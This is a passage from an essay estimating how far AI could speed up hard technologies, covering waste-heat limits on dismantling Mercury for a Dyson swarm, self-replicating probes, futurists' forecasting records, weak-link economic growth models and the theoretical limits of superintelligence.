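| 6 months | 6 weeks | 6 years |
| 1 month | 12 days | 21 months |
| None | 2 days | 3.5 months |

This simplified calculation gives 36 years for the original delay instead of 31, so the other totals may also be slightly too long. With a six-month delay, the job would take five or six years.

The five years were a deliberately cautious guess, and an AI that was good at designing factories might do far better. But to finish within Cotra's year or two, it would have to mine and refine the material for each collector, then manufacture and deploy it, all in about a month. That assumes the first equipment is already on Mercury.

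A larger starting base would help less. Landing with 1,000 square kilometres of panels would save ten doublings, or about seven years if the delay is five years and little more than one year if it is six months.

### Waste heat

The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* describes a problem that could add centuries to the plan. Near the end of the 31 years, much of the Sun's output would be going to Mercury, and any of it that turned into heat there would have to radiate from the surface.

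A surface of area A at temperature T, in kelvins, radiates at most

P = σAT⁴

watts, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Mercury's area is about 7.4 × 10¹³ square metres. To radiate the Sun's entire output, its surface would have to reach about 97,000 K, more than 16 times as hot as the surface of the Sun.

The machines would have to stay much cooler than that. Much of Mercury melts at around 2,000 K, and at that temperature the planet radiates 6.7 × 10¹⁹ watts. Taking it apart against its own gravity needs 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If each joule of lifting leaves one joule of heat behind, the job takes at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ ÷ 6.7 × 10¹⁹ seconds, or roughly 850 years. The answer depends heavily on how hot the surface can get:

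| Surface temperature | What happens at about this temperature | Time to remove Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Rock and iron are still solid | 14,000 years |
| 2,000 K | Rock and iron melt | 850 years |
| 3,000 K | Rock and iron boil | 170 years |
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant known material melts | 53 years |

Growth would follow the original plan for about two decades before reaching this limit. After that, more collectors would not help, because Mercury couldn't get rid of the extra heat.

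Assuming one joule of heat per joule of lifting is generous to Armstrong and Sandberg, who assume that processing and losses take nine joules for every joule of lifting. If all nine became heat on Mercury, radiating it away at 2,000 K would take about 7,700 years. However, factories in orbit could do some of the processing and release that heat there.

A better launcher could make the 850 years much shorter, because nothing in physics requires a joule of waste heat for every joule of lifting. Armstrong and Sandberg note that an electromagnetic gun with superconducting coils could in theory be almost 100% efficient. If only 1% of the energy became heat, the time would fall to about nine years. But known superconductors work only when they are very cold, and these would be on a planet hot enough to melt iron. The equipment receiving the power would also produce heat.

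The plan would not break the second law of thermodynamics, although some critics have made this stronger claim. Mirrors cannot make sunlight more intense than it is at the Sun's surface, and the plan would deliver far more power than that to each square metre of Mercury. But the collectors would first convert the sunlight into electricity or microwaves, which don't have this limit. A computer chip, for example, can use more power per square centimetre than the solar panels that run it produce. The conversion would release heat in space, which the second law allows, so the difficulty is the heat left on Mercury.

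### Lighter collectors and colder places

Thinner collectors would do the most to solve the heat problem. Armstrong and Sandberg expected a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by stiffer struts. Iron film of that thickness weighs about 8 grams per square metre, 1/500 of the average they allowed. A complete swarm would need about 3.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms of film. Even if half the mined material were waste, lifting enough for the film would take about three years at a surface temperature of 2,000 K, or 45 years at 1,000 K. Struts, engines and solar cells would add to these times.

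If heat were no obstacle, using 500 times less material would save only nine doublings, or about a year with a six-month delay. Once heat limits how much the launchers can lift each year, the construction time is proportional to the mass, and the same change saves centuries. Finding a lighter design is thinking work, so an AI could help a lot. Someone would still have to find out whether such thin sheets keep their shape in orbit for years.

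Asteroids would be easier to take apart than a planet. A body with a tenth of Mercury's radius and the same density has a hundredth of the surface area to radiate heat, but needs only a hundred-thousandth of the energy to take apart. At 2,000 K, and with the same heat per joule of lifting, dismantling it could take about ten months, compared with 850 years for Mercury. Two such bodies would supply enough material for the film.

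The asteroid belt receives about one-fiftieth as much sunlight as Mercury, so solar collection there would grow more slowly at first. Refining metal also takes several megajoules per kilogram in either place. But lifting rock off an asteroid takes so little energy that machines could carry it away raw and refine it at many separate sites, each radiating its own heat.

In later comments on the plan, Sandberg accepted that heat could slow down concentrated mining and said that this was a reason to work at many places in the asteroid belt. He now prefers collectors made of foil so light that the pressure of sunlight holds them up against the Sun's gravity. For a perfect mirror, this works at about 1.5 grams per square metre, so a full sphere at Mercury's distance would have a mass of around 6 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, a five-thousandth of Mercury's. The largest asteroids could supply that much material,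 so Mercury would not need to be mined.

Sandberg's main worry was how many of each kind of machine to build at each stage. Building too many mines early on would leave too few factories, and building too few mines would leave factories idle. AI should be very good at this kind of planning. It would still need to know how long each machine took to build and how often it failed, and nobody has run such machines in space.

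Other suggestions look worse. Storing the waste heat inside Mercury would warm the whole planet by more than one degree per second at full solar power, and heat spreads through rock far too slowly to reach the interior. Throwing rock a few hundred metres up for a passing satellite to catch would move much of the heat to the satellite, but nobody has worked out how large the satellite must be to survive. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* also considers using light pressure to spin Mercury until pieces fly off its equator. This would take about 11 years with the Sun's full output, so the builders would already need a finished swarm to capture it.

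A finished swarm would also need maintenance. *Ground to Dust* (2025) points out that collisions become harder to avoid as the collectors become larger and more numerous. Fragments from one collision can cause others, so a neglected swarm might destroy itself. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) accepts that machines could build a swarm from Mercury within decades, but doubts that anyone could maintain a large one for very long. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) is more optimistic and suggests using the pressure of sunlight as well as gravity to stack the orbits in parallel, so that they don't cross. Careful design could therefore reduce the danger, but making a swarm last a million years would still be much harder than making one last a few.

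### Probes that copy themselves

Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm was meant to power the launch of self-replicating probes, which are Denain and Ho's example of a clearly defined technology. In the case that gives the paper its title, six hours of the swarm's power would launch two fusion-powered probes toward every reachable galaxy, about 1.5 billion probes in all, at 80% of the speed of light.

The six-hour figure assumes that the part of the probe that lands and makes copies weighs only 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg justify this by comparison with acorns, which can weigh as little as a gram and build something far larger from soil, air and sunlight. At the other extreme, they consider a 1980 design by Robert Freitas, whose copying machinery weighed 500 tonnes and needed 500 years to reproduce. With replicators that heavy, the time rises from six hours to 11,400 years. The two masses differ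 by a factor of 17 million, which suggests how uncertain any estimate is when nobody has fully designed such a machine.

A single starship doesn't require a Dyson swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg's slowest probe uses nuclear fission to brake, weighs 35 tonnes and travels at half the speed of light. Sending one with a 50% efficient launcher would take about 10²¹ joules, or more than a year and a half of humanity's current energy use.

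An industry much larger than today's could manage that, but the launcher would be enormous. Even if the probe could survive an acceleration of a thousand times Earth's gravity, an electromagnetic gun would need a barrel more than nine times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A laser or particle beam could push the probe without a barrel, but it would have to stay on target over a similar distance. Someone would have to build one of these launchers before Cotra's near-light-speed spacecraft could fly.

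The hardest step may be mining local material and building a copy of the probe, which most descriptions cover in a single sentence. In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, Marinko (2026) divides the difficulty into four parts.

First, the probe would have to separate useful elements from ordinary rock. On Earth this nearly always depends on gravity, water or air, which asteroids lack. Magnetic and electrostatic methods might work instead, but nobody has demonstrated them on an industrial scale, and they do badly with the fine, clinging dust that covers many asteroids.

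The probe would then need furnaces to make metal. Furnaces need heat-resistant linings, which are made in other furnaces. Marinko knows of no study that works through the whole loop process by process, starting from raw asteroid rock.

Another difficulty is that the machines can't make all their own parts. A 1980 NASA study assumed that a self-copying factory could make 90 to 96% of its own components and get the rest from Earth. Marinko calls the remaining few per cent the hardest part, because they include computer chips, precise bearings and sensors. Even wire insulation is a problem, since nearly all of it is plastic made from oil.

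Finally, the probe would have to still work when it arrived. Marinko considers voyages of tens of thousands of years, but the longest-running machines in deep space, the Voyager probes, have lasted about fifty years.

Readers of the article proposed answers to some of these problems. Carbon-rich asteroids are about 3 to 5% organic material, which could supply plastics. Spinning the factory would provide artificial gravity, and some asteroids already contain metallic iron. One reader knew a chemist who had worked on furnace linings for use in space and thought they would take a decade or two to develop. Several readers pointed to life as proof that something can copy itself from simple ingredients. These replies are reasonable, but somebody would still have to develop and test each approach. Ageing also matters much less for a fast probe, which could reach the nearest star in under ten years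 at half the speed of light.

Builders of a Dyson swarm could import difficult parts from Earth at first, but the factories in space would eventually have to make practically everything themselves, including chips. Even a swarm of the thinnest iron film would weigh about 330 quadrillion tonnes. If one part in a million of that came from Earth, the imports would weigh 330 billion tonnes, more than 170 years of the world's steel production.

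### Showing that something is possible and saying when

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering. They acknowledge that showing a machine is compatible with known physics is the easy part, and that estimating "when, how and if" anyone could build it is much subtler.

The method has had some impressive successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published an equation relating a rocket's final speed to its fuel and the speed of its exhaust. To reach 8 kilometres per second, a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen, with exhaust at about 4.4 kilometres per second, must weigh about six times as much full as empty. With gunpowder, whose exhaust moves at about 1 kilometre per second, it must weigh 3,000 times as much. So 41 years before any rocket reached space, Tsiolkovsky could tell which kind of fuel would work. Arthur C. Clarke proposed that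 three satellites, each staying above a fixed point on the equator, could relay signals around the world, about 19 years before the first such satellite was launched.

Denain and Ho admit in their Epoch AI essay that they picked these examples to make their point. That matters because Clarke made other forecasts too. In 1949, for example, he expected robot explorers to be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983.

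Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, used similar methods and got the date badly wrong. He wrote in *The Colonization of Space* (1974) that careful engineering and cost analysis showed people could build comfortable space settlements "within the next two decades". In *Space Colonies* (1976), he suggested that a colony of 10,000 people could be in orbit by 1990. By the end of that year, no more than about a dozen people had ever been in orbit at once. The missed date doesn't prove the design unworkable, because O'Neill had said only that people could build it if they chose to, and nobody paid for it.

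Several researchers have checked larger sets of forecasts, which avoids picking only the famous hits and misses:

| Forecasts | Share judged correct |
|---|---|
| Military information technology by 2020 | 87% |
| Military physical technology by 2020 | 65% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 47% |
| Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, for 2000 | 45% |
| Isaac Asimov | 44% |
| Robert Heinlein | 32% |

The military figures come from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), in which ten senior army scientists scored 81 forecasts from the 1990s. They counted a forecast as correct if a tested system existed anywhere by 2020, even if no army used it. The gap between information and physical technology is unlikely to be chance, and an earlier check of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts found a similar one. This is discouraging for Dyson swarms, which are a physical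 technology.

Forecasters do much worse when they have to get the date right. Kott and Perconti cite a study that counted a forecast as correct only if the date was off by no more than 30% of the predicted wait, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would pass if the technology arrived between 2014 and 2026. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of longer ones. The two studies used different forecasts, so the date requirement may not explain the whole difference. The result still fits the impression in *Futurism's Track Record* that futurists judge feasibility fairly well but are often too optimistic about timing.

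The scores for the three science fiction writers come from *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, for which Karnofsky commissioned a check of predictions in their non-fiction. Karnofsky considers getting about half right respectable for detailed predictions made thirty or more years ahead. Overconfidence was a bigger problem. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, argues that Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95% of their hundred forecasts to come true, twice as many as actually did.

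All these percentages depend on who does the scoring. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, and the checkers marked this wrong, which surprised at least one reader. *futurist predictions*, a much harsher review, gives the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% on a list of predictions that an admirer had scored at 86%. It finds that people who knew a subject deeply did better than those who applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan relies on exponential growth, and forecasts of this kind tend to miss details like the heat problem.

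Denain and Ho defend exploratory engineering partly by saying that finding a plausible pathway is easier than giving a date. But the last step of their proposal is to estimate how long the work would take, which is closer to giving a date. This is easier than ordinary forecasting in one respect, because it assumes that a builder has decided to go ahead and has the resources. O'Neill's lack of funding would therefore not count against such an estimate.

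The forecaster still has to think of every slow step. Allowing for waste heat raised Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate from 31 years to 850, and thinner collectors could bring the lifting time back down to a few years. An estimate that changes this much because of one overlooked constraint is a poor guide to the date, but other people could find the constraint and look for a way around it because Armstrong and Sandberg published their assumptions.

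## Which parts of the work AI shortens across the cases

The table divides the work on seven technologies into thinking, experiments and construction, and shows whose permission the builder needs. These categories apply even to jobs as different as building a Dyson swarm and testing a medicine. The table omits the axe because it was only the easy comparison for the nuclear weapon.

| Technology | Thinking work | Experiments | Construction | Permission | What AI shortens | What remains |
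|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | Physics and design; Los Alamos took 4% of spending | Measurements and a test explosion | Fissile-material plants, about 80% of spending | A government's decision; now also a treaty | Design, choice of methods, management | Building and running the plants |
| Mathematical proof | Nearly everything | None | None, once data centres exist | None | Nearly everything | Problems AI can't yet solve; human understanding |
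| New medicine | Target and molecule, 11% of rentosertib's timetable | Human trials, 55% | Little | Approval, 7% | The search for a target and molecule | Finding patients and treating them for a year |
| Biological weapon | Planning and solving problems | Laboratory work, with trial and error | A laboratory, but no vast factories | A treaty forbids it | Planning and some unwritten know-how | Manual practice; for new threats, research |
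| Molecular nanotechnology | Design and simulation | Perhaps 20 rounds, perhaps 200 | A specialised laboratory, then the first nanofactory | Little so far | Design and the choice of predictable reactions | Measuring unfamiliar reactions |
| Automated industry | Planning and control of robots | Finding out how long machines last | Nearly everything; about a year per doubling once it has the right mix of factories | Laws and a willingness to reinvest | Planning, and labour once robots exist | The time to double |
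| Dyson swarm | Design of light collectors and fast factories | Tests in space | About 55 doublings from one square kilometre | Unclear | The mass of collectors and the delay in making them | Travel, manufacturing and waste heat |

The figures for nuclear weapons and medicines come from real projects. The figures in the last three rows are calculations about things nobody has built, so they could be badly wrong.

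AI shortens the thinking in every case, but thinking is nearly the whole job only in mathematics. The other six technologies also need experiments. Construction takes most of the effort for the nuclear weapon, the automated industry and the Dyson swarm, but hardly any of the effort for a medicine.

AI may also speed up some kinds of thinking much less than others. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that a computer can check, such as mathematics, and its performance on open-ended work. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This result is early and the systems are improving quickly, but designing a nanofactory is closer to open-ended research than to proving a theorem.

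Large numbers of AIs may also help less than expected. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* page, Phil Trammell argues that the need to divide, coordinate and recombine their work could slow even millions of automated researchers.

### Why faster thinking makes physical difficulty matter more

Suppose two technologies each need ten years of thinking at the human pace. Technology A also needs 0.1 years of physical steps, or about five weeks, and technology B needs five years. The formula T = C/s + P gives these times:

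| Speed-up of thinking | Technology A | Technology B | Gap | B's time divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (human pace) | 10.1 years | 15 years | 4.9 years | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 years | 6 years | 4.9 years | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.2 years | 5.1 years | 4.9 years | 25.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 years | 5.01 years | 4.9 years | 45.5 |

At the human pace, B takes 50% longer than A. With a hundredfold speed-up, B takes about 25 times as long as A. The gap in years stays the same because the speed-up cuts the same amount of thinking time from both projects.

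Faster thinking does, however, shrink the difference in time between proving an easy theorem and a hard one, because that difference comes from the thinking each requires. It does not shorten a medicine's trials.

It is debatable whether the ratio or the gap matters more. Someone who wants to know what year B will arrive can ignore the ratio. But a gap of 4.9 years means more when everything else moves faster. At a hundred times the human pace, AIs could do 490 years' worth of thinking between A's arrival and B's. The gap alone also puts B outside Cotra's forecast of a year or two.

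Faster thinking can reverse the order in which technologies arrive. When Insilico Medicine began looking for a lung drug in 2019, the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 160 years, and a sensible forecaster would have expected the drug first. AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026, and the company doesn't expect approval for the drug until 2030.

### Weak links in the economy

Some economists apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They call a necessary step a weak link if it limits the whole however much the other steps improve. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting matrices, a common calculation. Computers do it almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

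Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of economic growth around this idea. In its simplest form, total output Y depends on the amount done of each task, Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited amount of one task makes total output unlimited. If σ is below 1, every task is essential.

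The equation is easiest to understand when σ is one half, because it then becomes

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …

This has the same form as T = C/s + P, with 1/Y as the time needed to produce one unit. Suppose the economy has two tasks and does two units of each, so Y is 1. Doing a hundred times as much of the first task raises Y only to 1.98, and no amount of it can raise Y above 2. Jones and Tonetti use a stricter σ of 0.3 in their main calculations, and an unlimited amount of the first task would then raise output by only about 35%.

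Computers provide one piece of evidence for a low σ. In an earlier draft, Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income paid to computers rose to 4.3% around 2000 and then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, companies would probably have spent a growing share of their income on it.

To estimate how much past growth came from automation, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks each industry depends on and label which ones machines did in each decade. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950, and have since taken over roughly 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with official data on output, labour and capital, and assumed that companies tend to automate the tasks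 where human labour is most expensive.

They then calculated what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but taken over no new ones. American private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (the growth in output that more labour and equipment don't explain) between 1950 and 2023. Better machines would soon have stopped helping much, because people would still have been doing all the other tasks at nearly the same speed.

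The 87% figure depends on uncertain inputs. With a σ of 0.1 it falls to 57%, and with a σ of 0.5 it rises to 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen. ChatGPT's estimates matter even more. In the main calculation, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, this minimum drops to 0.1 points. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case.

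If the main result is right, improving AI at tasks it already does well would bring smaller and smaller benefits. The large gains would come from extending it to new tasks, which for most of the technologies in the table would include running experiments and building things.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if AI did all the thinking. They assume that a third of the economy consists of tasks a remote worker could do, and that AI becomes infinitely productive at them. Under these assumptions, total output rises by less than a fifth. The calculation holds the amount of every other task fixed, so it leaves out anything the replaced workers could do elsewhere. The true gain would probably be larger, but still finite.

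A weak link can also do a lot of damage if it gets weaker. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, cites Jones and Tonetti's figures that making tasks worth 1% of the economy ten times as productive raises output by less than 1%, but making them a tenth as productive cuts it by 68%. Neely's example is a new router at one radio facility in Arkansas, which flooded the American aviation network with data and stopped flights across the country. An AI that did most steps of a project very well and one very badly could therefore be slower than an ordinary human team.

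### Replies from people who expect explosive growth

Economists usually call growth explosive when output rises by more than 30% a year. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth takes decades to reach that rate even if machines eventually take over every task. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060.

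Those who expect explosive growth sooner mostly accept that weak links exist but doubt that human labour will remain one for long. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that if AI can replace people in most or all tasks, investors can add workers as easily as they now add machines. They estimate that a computer that could do one person's work might cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that reinvested about 20% of its output would grow by more than 30% a year, even without new inventions. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about 50%.

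Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that robots will match typical human workers at general physical labour around 2030, whereas Jones's assumptions put this in the 2040s or later. It also predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. In its forecast, the remaining weak links are things like energy, which robots can help produce.

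This is a good reply where the weak link is a job that people do, but it helps much less where the weak link is a waiting time. If robots replaced every nurse and doctor in rentosertib's Phase 3 trial, each patient would still have to take the drug for a year.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) agree that explosive economic growth is possible in theory and think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. But they call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. It would require several things at once, including fast automation of the whole economy, companies willing to invest, and consumers who keep spending on what machines make. They have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

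Even a correct forecast of economic growth would not establish when particular technologies will be built. Denain and Ho point out in a note to their Epoch AI essay that measured growth could fall even if machines did all the work and production exploded in every ordinary sense. A weak-link model of a single technology would be more useful, but its links would have to be specific experiments and machines.

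Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a different objection to Jones and Tonetti's model. The model assumes that new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, but companies would direct their research at whatever was holding them back, because that would be most profitable. Coey admits that nobody has yet built a model that accounts for this. The objection matters for P because AIs with plenty of time to think would presumably spend much of it looking for ways to shorten the physical steps.

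### Ways to shorten the physical steps

Total experiment time is roughly the number of rounds times the length of each round. Running tests in parallel and choosing them better both reduce the number of rounds.

Suppose a new battery keeps failing because one of its 64 ingredients is contaminated, and each test takes a month. An engineer who replaces one ingredient at a time with a clean supply might need 63 months to find the contaminated one. Replacing half of the remaining candidates each time would take six months.

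A cleverer engineer could do it in one month by making six batches at once. The engineer would use a clean version of each ingredient in some batches and a possibly contaminated version in others, following a different pattern for every ingredient. Six batches allow 64 patterns, so the pattern of failures would identify the contaminated ingredient.

Better planning has cut more than five years to one month without making any test faster. This works because there is only one culprit and every batch test has a clear result. Many experiments are messier, and doctors can't give one patient 32 new drugs at once to see whether any of them works. No plan can get the answer in less than a month, because a single test takes that long. If the choice of each experiment depends on the result of the one before, the builder has to run them one after the other.

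A forecaster could estimate the minimum number of rounds by studying a finished project and counting only the experiments that someone who already knew the answer would have needed. The estimate would be too low for a real builder, who also has to rule out wrong answers, but it would give a rough idea of how many rounds a builder could avoid through better planning.

A third way to save time is to replace a slow test with a quick one. If one drug candidate in ten works, a full trial takes a year, and a company runs one trial at a time, finding a drug that works takes ten years on average. Screening candidates first with a one-month test that passes every good one and rejects 80% of the bad ones would cut the average to about three years and eight months. A perfect one-month test would cut it to 22 months, including a year for the final trial.

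As with early measures of lung capacity, the company could learn how good its quick test was only by comparing it with full trials.

With unlimited money, the company could instead run ten full trials at once. That would be hard for a rare disease, because all ten trials would have to recruit from the same small group of patients.

One technology can also speed up another. Suppose a machine would take 20 years of physical work with existing equipment, but a better tool would make that work four times as fast. If the tool took three years to develop, building it first would cut the total to eight years. If the tool took 16 years, the total would be 21 years, one year longer than without it.

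An automated industry could be a tool of this kind for a Dyson swarm, since it would supply robots, rockets and laboratories in large numbers. Molecular nanotechnology could speed up the construction of almost anything. Such tools are probably the most promising way for the fast forecast to come true, because they can reduce the difference in how many years easy and hard technologies take to build. Technologies that need a lot of physical work also have the most to gain from better tools.

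However, the first tool has to be built with existing equipment. In Binder's model, today's economy would have to shift toward making machines before it could double every year, so an automated industry could not help other large projects much in its first year or two. If nanotechnology turned out to need 200 rounds of experiments, everything that depended on it would also be late. Forecasters who follow Denain and Ho's method could first estimate dates for the tools that would speed up the most other work, then use those dates in their other estimates.

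### People, organisations and competition

AI can write an application for approval in minutes, but a regulator may still take months to decide. Kapoor and colleagues think such delays will be common. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by progress in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor presented an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

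Kapoor and colleagues criticise both people who assume that a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles and people who identify an obstacle and stop there. In their view, someone who says that clinical trials will delay new medicines is right, but should go on to ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators could work differently.

Organisation mattered for earlier technologies too, if Hymans is right that bad management slowed the later nuclear weapons projects. But Kapoor and colleagues are mainly concerned with how AI changes society, which involves millions of people and organisations. The first nanofactory might need the cooperation of only one government or company. Their argument is therefore stronger for medicines and household robots, which many people have to accept, than for a single machine in a laboratory.

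Competition might also push people to remove these obstacles. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but argue that this would generally require lasting cooperation between countries. Governments might have to control many developers while the cost of training AI kept falling and the rewards for using it were enormous. Binder makes a similar argument about automated industry.

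This argument is fairly convincing for weapons and heavy industry, because a country that holds back may put itself in danger. It is weaker where falling behind is less dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues note that people still resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. Governments may also cooperate if they all fear the same technology, as the scientists who warned about mirror life hope they will.

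Even when competition removes political obstacles, the physical ones remain. Fear that Germany would get the bomb first drove the Manhattan Project, but building and running its plants still took years.

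## Whether an AI could be capable enough for difficulty not to matter

Denain and Ho wrote that the date of each technology depends on its difficulty "unless AIs can do more or less anything". This exception could mean that a very capable AI would eventually build whatever physics allows. It could also mean that the AI would build all those things equally soon, say within a year or two. Or some might take longer than others, but not by enough to affect anyone's decisions.

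### Building whatever physics allows

In *Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012), the physicist David Deutsch tries to restate physics in terms of which changes can be made to happen and which cannot. He calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a machine could perform it or how well the machine could retain that ability.

Suppose no law of nature forbids a task, but people would fail at it whatever they knew. Their failure would then be a regularity of nature. In a longer version of the argument, quoted in *Travelling at the speed of light*, Deutsch adds that every regularity in nature has an explanation, which would be a law or follow from one. A law would therefore forbid the task, which contradicts the assumption. Deutsch concludes that people can do anything the laws of nature don't forbid, if they have the right knowledge.

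A sceptic could deny that every regularity has an explanation. But even if Deutsch is right, his conclusion is of little use for predicting when a technology will be built. He calls a lack of knowledge or wealth a "parochial" obstacle, meaning one that doesn't make a task impossible, and most of what makes a technology difficult is parochial in this sense.

Deutsch also doesn't count building the machine that performs a task, or finding the materials for that machine, as part of the task. He calls the version of a task that includes these preparations "pharaonic", after the biblical pharaoh who made his slaves find their own materials for bricks. By Drexler's calculations, a nanofactory might copy itself in an hour, but the pharaonic version of that task includes all the work needed to make the first nanofactory.

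In *Constructor theory of time*, Deutsch and Marletto (2025) explain that laws written in this form cannot refer to time. They treat this as a problem to solve, since physics has to describe how long things take.

The longer version of Deutsch's argument covers tasks that someone must perform "in a given time with given resources". Building a Dyson swarm within a year, starting from today's equipment, is such a task, so either a law of nature forbids it or the right knowledge would make it achievable, but the argument doesn't show which. If the builder had to run experiments to get that knowledge, they would take time in addition to the year.

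Deutsch complains that disputes about whether controlled fusion or molecular assemblers are possible have depended more on intuition than on science. He says a valid argument that something is impossible must rely on a law of nature. This is a fair criticism of some exchanges between Drexler and Smalley, but it doesn't help to decide whether an assembler would take two years or two hundred to build.

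Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposes the technological completion conjecture, which is that unless people effectively stop developing science and technology, they will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom points out that this could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard for people ever to develop, however long they tried. Or people might keep inventing other things and never develop it.

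The conjecture is about which capabilities people will eventually have. Bostrom allows that they might get some sooner by funding one line of research instead of another. He also expects neglected technologies to become easier as instruments and understanding improve, until developing them takes only a tiny effort. This fits the definition of difficulty as depending on the starting stock of knowledge and equipment, but the improvements take time.

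Bostrom compares forecasting to following a traveller. We may have no idea where she will be an hour after setting out, but still know that she will have arrived after five hours. Similarly, when Kokotajlo and titotal discussed nanotechnology, they disagreed about the next few years although they agreed about the next million.

### Building everything within a year or two

Computer scientists already know of a method that can solve any problem whose answer is quick to check, even if it is hard to find, such as filling in a large sudoku or finding a short proof. In *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin stated that for any such problem there is a method that takes the shortest possible time, apart from a constant factor and an added amount that grows only modestly with the length of the problem.

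The computer runs every possible program a little at a time and checks any answer that a program produces. It spends less time on longer programs, halving a program's share for every extra bit of length. Suppose the fastest program that solves the problem is L bits long and runs for a time T, and that its answer takes a time V to check. As *Searching for Bobby Fisher* explains, the search then takes about

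2^L × (T + V)

If running the right program and checking its answer together take one second, the times are:

| Length of the right program | Search time | On a computer a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 12 days | 1 second |
| 30 bits | 34 years | 18 minutes |
| 40 bits | 35,000 years | 13 days |
| 50 bits | 36 million years | 36 years |

Levin's method can solve every problem of this kind that has a solution, but some take vastly longer than others. A faster computer shortens all the times by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. The method is also far too slow to use in practice, because the search time doubles with each additional bit in the program it has to find, and 50 bits is only about six typed characters.

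Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced the huge multiplier with a factor of five by also searching for proofs that particular programs work and run fast. The proof search adds time, which can be enormous. And if the fastest program takes a second for one problem and a thousand years for another, no general method can make the times equal.

An intelligent searcher would use its experience to decide which programs to try, rather than trying them in order of length. Suppose the right program takes time T to run and its answer takes time V to check. If the searcher spent a share q of its time on that program, the search would take (T + V)/q. Better judgement could raise q from one in a trillion to nearly one, but even a searcher that picked the right program immediately would need T + V.

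Most technologies are slow to check, so they fall outside the class that Levin studied. For a new medicine, V includes a clinical trial, however good the company is at choosing molecules.

Physics also makes a common deadline impossible for at least some technologies. Denain and Ho's self-replicating probe has to reach another star. The nearest is 4.2 light years away, so the trip must take more than four years, and news of the landing would take another four to come back. Counting the probe as developed when it leaves would avoid this delay, but nobody would yet know whether it worked. The energy needed to smelt metal also limits how fast a solar industry can double, and waste heat limits how fast anyone can take Mercury apart.

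The Google DeepMind researchers who denied that superintelligence would be omnipotent discuss such limits at length in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). They mention the speed of light, the minimum energy that computing requires and the time it takes to move matter. They add that AI would have to wait for any experiment it couldn't simulate precisely enough, and that some mathematical questions can't be answered by any computer.

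The system they have in mind would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, in perhaps a tenth of the time. If it were exactly ten times as fast, a project that would take those experts a century would still take it a decade.

Genewein and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell from general limits of this kind whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a human brain. Even if a technology is consistent with every limit they mention, it could take a week or a century to build.

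### Obstacles on the way to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues also list seven things that might slow the development of superintelligence itself, with possible ways around each:

| Possible obstacle | What might overcome it |
|---|---|
| Good training data run out | Simulations, data from AI, methods that learn from less |
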